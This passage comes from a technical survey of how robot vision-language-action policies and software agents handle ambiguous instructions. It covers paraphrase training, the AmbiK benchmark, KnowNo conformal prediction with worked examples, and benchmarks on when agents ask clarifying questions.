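Paraphrase training doesn't always work this well. Watts and Cui studied a π0 model whose training already included rephrased instructions, which had improved its success on naturally worded requests by 20% in relative terms. Even so, the model put an eggplant on a sponge in 69% of trials when the instruction called the eggplant purple, but in only 8% when the instruction left out the colour. On LIBERO, π0.5 succeeded every time when told to "switch on the stove" and 2% of the time when told to "switch on the hot plate". These cases are extreme because the researchers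 searched for wordings with large effects, so they are compatible with π0.5's high average on LIBERO-PRO's reworded instructions.

Such failures may arise in the action module rather than the language encoder. *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) compares a policy's behaviour under an instruction and a paraphrase in the same conditions, and intervenes just before the last layer that passes language information to the action module. It concludes that the language backbone preserved the correct task but the action module mishandled it.

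Watts and Cui rewrote requests to suit the policy instead of adding paraphrases. They used a language model to write 10 to 20 rules based on which wordings had worked. One rule was to keep "plate" and never replace it with "dish". Another model, which also sees the scene, uses the rules to rewrite each request once before the robot starts. On 12 tasks not used to write the rules, this improved π0's success by 16% to 27% in relative terms, without changing the policy.

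### What paraphrasing leaves unchanged

None of this separates two tasks that share a sentence. A paraphraser that reads only "press the light switch" has the same words to work from for lamp_on and lamp_off. Whatever new wording ℓ′ it writes,

H(T|s,ℓ′) ≥ H(T|s,ℓ).

"Push the button for the lamp" is as ambiguous as the original. If the paraphraser writes "turn on the light" for both tasks, the instruction sounds clearer but is wrong for every lamp_off recording.

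Many paraphrasing methods are designed not to add information. The prompt in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), for example, limits changes to "semantically meaningless" ones. This is sensible for testing whether a policy tolerates new wording, but an ambiguous instruction will stay ambiguous.

Automatic paraphrases can also create new ambiguity. A researcher working with Li and Tan read the 240 paraphrases from their tests and found that 78 seemed to change the task, although a language model had approved all of them. The main results held for the rest. In a training set, errors at that rate would leave many demonstrations paired with instructions that don't match them.

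A sentence shared by two tasks can do harm when training pulls paraphrases together. *CoBoVLA* (2026) converts each instruction into a few discrete codes and trains the codes of one wording to predict those of another, using 27,222 paraphrases from a language model. LIBERO's instructions are mostly specific enough for this, but in RLBench, "press the light switch" would count as a paraphrase of "turn on the lamp" in one task and of "turn off the lamp" in the other, so training would pull these opposite instructions towards the same codes.

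Telling the tasks apart requires information that isn't in the sentence. *Task Robustness via Re-Labelling Vision-Action Robot Data* (2026) gives a vision-language model the first frame of each recording along with the instruction. The model can then rewrite "pick up the blue coffee mug" as "retrieve the coffee mug next to the laptop". A model given only the text would have to invent the laptop. In the light switch example, a frame showing a dark bulb would be enough for the model to write "turn on the lamp".

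If there are two mugs and the original instruction just says "pick up the mug", the labeller has to see the rest of the recording, as in hindsight labelling, because the first frame doesn't show which mug the robot took. RLBench's developers have an easier option, since the labels lamp_on and lamp_off already contain the missing word.

New recordings can add tasks as well as words. Li, Deng and colleagues turned everyday videos of people's hands into about a million short episodes whose instructions use a much wider vocabulary than those in existing robot datasets. After fine-tuning on the same robot data, their model averaged 64.6% with new objects and backgrounds, compared with 7.8% for a version pretrained on Open X-Embodiment. The improvement can't be attributed to language alone, because the videos also show far more varied scenes and movements.

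Better labels help a policy learn how the tasks differ, but they don't change what people say to it. People will still tell a robot trained on "take the mug next to the laptop" to "pick up the mug" in a kitchen with two mugs, and it will have to guess or ask.

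## Instructions that leave several tasks open: AmbiK

"Bring me the cup" is ambiguous when there are two cups on the table, just as "pick up the bottle" was with two bottles in view. The robot can guess, ask, or look for other evidence, such as what the person did earlier. Asking is the obvious remedy, but the robot also has to recognise when a question is needed, because one that asked about every request would be tiresome to use.

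### Kitchen tasks in pairs

*AmbiK* (Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues, 2025) is a text-only dataset built to test this. It contains 1,000 pairs of kitchen tasks. Both tasks in a pair come with the same list of objects, about 23 on average. In one pair, the clear instruction tells the robot to make coffee and pour it into "a ceramic mug". The ambiguous one says only "a mug", and the list includes a ceramic mug and a glass one.

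AmbiK defines an instruction as ambiguous if at least one step of the plan allows several choices in the given environment and a wrong choice may have undesirable consequences. "Pick up the cup" is therefore ambiguous only in a kitchen with more than one cup. The definition does not take earlier conversation into account. If there are several cups, AmbiK counts "put the cup on the kitchen table" as ambiguous even just after "bring me the ceramic cup", when it would be clear in real life.

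AmbiK sorts the ambiguous tasks by the knowledge that would settle them.

| Type | Share of pairs | Example of what is unclear | What the robot should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences | 42% | Which mug to use for coffee | Ask |
| Common sense | 42.5% | Which appliance to use for toasting bread | Work it out |
| Safety | 15.5% | Which plate can go in the microwave | Work it out |

The scoring counts any question about a safety task as a mistake. This seems too strict, and Ivanova and colleagues themselves write that obvious questions are less of a problem when they concern safety.

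### KnowNo: asking when several options remain

Three of the five methods they tested use conformal prediction, a statistical technique that turns a model's scores into a set of options likely to include the right one. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, brought it to robot planning with a method called KnowNo:

1. A language model reads the instruction and a description of the scene, and writes four possible next actions, labelled A to D. The system adds E, "an option not listed here".
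2. The model chooses the best letter. The probabilities it gives the five letters serve as scores.
3. The system keeps every option whose score reaches a cutoff.
4. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person.

The cutoff comes from past cases in which a person has marked the right option. If the model gave the right option in case i a score of fᵢ, the case gets the value κᵢ = 1 − fᵢ, which is high when the model did badly. For N cases and a target success rate of 1 − ε, the system sorts these values from lowest to highest and takes the one in position

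⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. This value is q̂, and the cutoff is 1 − q̂.

Suppose the target is 80% and there are four past cases.

| Past request | Score of the right option | κ |
|---|---|---|
| "Bring me the blue cup" | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| "Bring me something to stir with" | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| "Put the bowl away" | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| "Bring me a plate" | 0.40 | 0.60 |

The position is (4 + 1) × 0.8 = 4, so q̂ is the highest of the four values, 0.60, and the cutoff is 0.40. For "bring me the cup", the model gives the blue cup 0.48 and the red cup 0.43. Both scores are above the cutoff, so the robot asks which cup to bring. If the scores were 0.75 and 0.15, the robot would bring the blue cup without asking.

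The method relies on the new request coming from the same source as the other four cases. Each of the five is then equally likely to be the one on which the model does worst. The cutoff excludes the right option only when the new request is that worst case, which happens at most one time in five.

### What the guarantee covers

The right option is guaranteed to be in the set at least 80% of the time, averaged over new requests and possible samples of past cases. The rate for a particular sample can be lower. With a sample of four cases, there is a 41% chance (0.8⁴) that the true rate is below 80%. Ren and colleagues used 400 cases and a stricter setting, which gave them a 99% chance of drawing a sample that meets the target.

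It is also an average over clear and ambiguous requests. If half of all requests are clear and the robot gets all of those right, it can reach 80% overall while getting only 60% of the ambiguous ones right.

The guarantee still holds when scores are poorly calibrated, but the robot has to ask for help more often. Suppose a weaker model had given the right plate a score of only 0.05. The cutoff would fall to 0.05, most options would pass, and the robot would ask almost every time. Ren and colleagues saw a milder version of this on kitchen tasks with an 85% target. The system asked for help in 67% of cases with PaLM-2L and in 86% with GPT-3.5, a language model that tended to favour the letters D and E. It reached a correct plan 87% of the time with both models.

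The guarantee may not hold if conditions change. If the robot moves to a kitchen with six similar cups, the right cup's score might fall below 0.40 in half of all requests. The set would then miss the right cup half the time, and the method cannot detect this. Even within one task, the robot's own actions change what it sees next, so for tasks with several steps Ren and colleagues calibrate on whole sequences, using the lowest score the right option received at any step.

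The guarantee also assumes that people answer truthfully and that the robot can carry out the plan. In the kitchen trials with PaLM-2L, the real robot completed only 76% of tasks, despite having the right plan for 87%. When it never asked questions, it had the right plan for 62% and completed 51%.

### How the methods did on AmbiK

Besides KnowNo, Ivanova and colleagues tested LAP, which also considers whether each action is possible, and LofreeCP, which estimates confidence from repeated answers instead of the model's internal probabilities. They compared these with two simple baselines, one that asks the model whether it is certain and one that never asks for help. They calibrated on 100 tasks with a target of 80% and tested on 800. The table shows how often some of these combinations asked a question.

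| Method and model | Clear tasks | Preferences | Common sense | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo, GPT-4 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| KnowNo, Llama-3-8B | 52% | 50% | 52% | 52% |
| LofreeCP, GPT-4 | 22% | 18% | 27% | 19% |
| LofreeCP, Llama-3-8B | 75% | 77% | 77% | 81% |
| LofreeCP, Llama-2-7B | 100% | 99% | 100% | 100% |

A good method would ask often about preferences and rarely in other cases. All of these methods asked roughly as often when the robot didn't need an answer as when it did.

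Ivanova and colleagues also counted how often a method kept more options for the ambiguous task in a pair than for the clear one. The best result was 44%, for LofreeCP with Llama-3-8B. A method that kept a random number of options would score a little under 50%, depending on how often the numbers were equal, so this isn't evidence that any method could tell the tasks apart. (The paper's text says that only LofreeCP reached 10%, which doesn't match its own table.)

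These results are weaker evidence against conformal prediction than they look. The paper reports a q̂ of 1.00 for KnowNo with both GPT models. That would make the cutoff 0, so every option would pass and the robot would always ask for help, yet the reported help rate is zero. Perhaps rounding hides a tiny cutoff, or the implementation differs from the formula. On KnowNo's own, simpler data, the team came close to the original results, with the robot asking for help in 85% of cases and succeeding in 79%. The models also date from 2023 and 2024, so the scores are weak evidence of how current models would perform.

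### Unclear objects and unclear actions

AmbiK gives the robot a list of objects, but a real robot has to work out whether it has seen two cups or the same cup twice. In *3D Instruction Ambiguity Detection*, Ding, Tang and colleagues (2026) test this with 22,081 instructions about 703 scanned rooms. They kept an instruction only if three annotators agreed on whether it was ambiguous.

An instruction can be ambiguous about the object or about the action. In referential ambiguity, the object is unclear. There may be several cups, "the large chair" could describe more than one chair, or "to the left of" may depend on where the speaker stands. In execution ambiguity, the object is clear but the action isn't. "Deal with the cup" could mean setting it upright, moving it or throwing it away. A robot needs to know which kind it faces, because asking "Which cup?" won't help if it doesn't know what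 to do with the cup.

| Model | Clear instructions judged correctly | Several matching objects | Unclear action |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video | 98% | 3% | 1% |
| LLaVA-Video | 21% | 90% | 92% |
| Qwen3-VL | 78% | 28% | 23% |
| AmbiVer | 68% | 54% | 59% |

The first two models mostly gave the same answer whatever the instruction. AmbiVer, the team's own system, was more balanced, but its overall accuracy was only 66.2%, compared with 52.5% for always answering "ambiguous".

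AmbiVer extracts the object's name from the instruction, finds candidates in the video frames and merges views that seem to show the same object. It then gives Qwen3-VL a picture of each candidate and an overhead map of the room, and prompts the model for a verdict. Accuracy fell to 58.6% without the merging step, because one chair filmed from two sides counted as two chairs. It was 54.0% without any images.

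Training on the dataset raised the other models' scores to between 77% and 83% on new rooms. Some of that gain may come from learning the style of the ambiguous instructions, since a language model wrote many of them from templates.

### A vague sentence and a demonstration

Sometimes a demonstration supplies what an instruction leaves out. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) uses each to clarify the other. Its robot carries a coffee mug across a table with a laptop on it and a person nearby. "Stay away" doesn't specify from what, but if the user also guides the robot's arm in a curve around the laptop, they probably mean the laptop.

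To clarify the instruction, a language model compares the demonstrated path with the shortest path between the same two points. It then completes the instruction so that it explains the difference, for example as "stay away from the laptop".

The demonstration needs clarifying too, because the same path may also have passed close to the person by chance. The robot learns a reward function r(s|ℓ), which scores each state s under the instruction ℓ, and with few demonstrations it might learn to reward closeness to people. The language model therefore marks which of the 19 numbers that describe the state matter for the completed instruction. For the laptop, these are the positions of the robot's hand and the laptop. Training then adds the penalty

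Σ_j (1 − m_j) · |r(s⁽ʲ⁾|ℓ) − r(s|ℓ)|,

where m_j is 1 if number j matters and 0 if it doesn't, and s⁽ʲ⁾ is the same state with random noise added to number j. If noise in the person's position changes the reward from 2.0 to 1.4, the penalty is 0.6. The same change caused by the laptop's position costs nothing.

With clear instructions, this method needed up to 4.7 times less data than an earlier one that used the instruction only as an input. With vague instructions, the language model's suggestions included the right meaning 76.4% of the time, but that test covered only six preferences about staying close to or away from the table, the laptop or the person. Hwang and colleagues trained the reward models on the most accurate of five rounds of clarification, so the later results are probably better than a typical round would give.

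A demonstration can also be ambiguous. If the path curves around both the laptop and the person, the language model may return both interpretations. Few people would want to demonstrate fetching a cup each time they ask for one, so demonstrations suit lasting preferences better than single requests.

### Software agents that could ask

Software agents face the same problem, and tests of the finished program show whether they understood the request. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) shortened 500 real reports of software problems to leave out important details. A second language model played the user and could answer the agents' questions using the full report. When the prompt required agents to ask questions, they solved up to 74% more problems than when they couldn't ask. Asking brought Claude Sonnet 4 to 89% of the performance it had with full reports.

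Agents rarely asked questions on their own. In a separate test, each agent received either a full or a shortened report and could choose whether to ask questions. With a neutral prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to ask questions for 44% of the shortened reports and asked unnecessary ones for 8% of the full reports. A prompt describing questions as critical to success reduced these figures to 18% and 3%. Qwen 3 Coder never asked questions under any prompt. With moderate encouragement, Llama 3.1 asked questions for 95% of the full reports.

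Some missing information only becomes apparent once the work is under way. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) hid three to five necessary pieces of information in each of 300 tasks, half of them database queries and half programming. The table shows how many tasks each model solved in at least one of three attempts.

| Model | Queries, everything given | Queries, must ask | Programming, everything given | Programming, must ask |
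|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |

An agent that misses one piece of information fails the whole task, so these rates understate how much the agents asked. Claude Opus 4.6 obtained 61% of the missing information for the queries and 35% for the programming tasks.

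Newer models do much better when instructed to ask questions before they start. In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) based 100 tasks on real freelance jobs worth at least $4,000 each. An AI client answered the agent's questions, and the agent then built the software without further help.

| What the agent had | GPT-5.6 Luna | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| The client's first request | 6% | 5% |
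| The request and answers to its questions | 49% | 39% |
| All the requirements | 75% | 71% |

The best model, GPT-6 Astra, completed 67% of the tasks after asking questions. The prompt told agents to clarify important details, so the study doesn't show whether they would have asked unprompted. Even when the client had fully explained an initially hidden requirement, agents sometimes got it wrong. When Li and colleagues questioned them about these requirements, the agents still answered incorrectly on 2.8% to 6.4% of them, depending on the model.

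Results for agents that operate phones are similar. In *AmbiBench* (2026), AutoGLM, which couldn't ask the user questions, completed 65.2% of tasks with detailed instructions and none with ambiguous ones. Fairy, which could ask questions but was weaker at carrying out tasks, completed 26.2% of those with incomplete instructions. *iPrefBench* (2026) distinguishes between details that an agent could infer from the user's history and details that only the user knows. By default, the best agent asked for only 44.3% of the second kind.

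### When a question is worth asking

Whether a robot should ask depends on what a mistake would cost. Let p be the probability that its best guess is right, W the cost of a wrong guess and Q the cost of a question. If the answer would settle the matter, asking is worthwhile when

(1 − p) · W > Q.

Suppose a question takes 5 seconds and swapping the wrong cup for the right one takes 30. If the person is equally likely to want either of two cups, guessing wastes 15 seconds on average, so the robot should ask. If the person chooses the blue cup nine times out of ten, bringing it without asking wastes only 3 seconds on average, so the robot should do that. If putting a metal bowl in a microwave could cause damage as bad as losing an hour, even a 1% chance of that damage is as bad as losing 36 seconds, so the robot should ask.

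KnowNo can't make this distinction because its target counts a wrong cup and a damaged microwave as equal failures. But its guarantee holds even when the model's probabilities are wrong, whereas the cost rule needs an accurate p.

Poor questions also have drawbacks beyond the time they take. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained a small model to write questions for a coding agent, rewarding it for questions that concerned useful information and that a typical user could answer.

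| Who wrote the questions | Questions per problem | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 22.4% |
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 35.6% |
| The trained model | 3.0 | 36.8% |
| The trained model, without the reward for answerable questions | 2.5 | 24.4% |
| Nobody, but the agent had the full report | 0 | 41.6% |

The trained model matched GPT-5 while asking about two fewer questions per problem. When trained without the reward for answerable questions, it still asked almost as many questions but lost nearly all the benefit. The team suggests that unanswerable questions add useless text to the agent's input.

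A fair score should therefore penalise needless questions as well as silence. Trinh and colleagues use

Ask-F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

where P is the share of questions that concern missing information and R is the share of missing information that the agent obtains. An agent that asks 50 questions and fills four of five gaps has R = 0.8, but if only four of the questions were relevant, P is 0.08 and the score is just 0.145. Training a model with 32 billion parameters on a reward based on this score improved both its questions and its success rate, and the gains carried over between database and programming tasks.

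An agent also benefits from knowing what to ask about. *RealSWE* (2026) suggests that the most useful detail in a coding request is the desired behaviour for a bug fix and the motivation for a new feature. An agent may be able to infer either from the existing code without asking the user.

*AM-Bench* (2026) recommends that agents ask about a missing requirement before taking any action that depends on it. A robot told to "bring me the cup" can go to the table first, since both cups are there, and it may then see that one of them is dirty.
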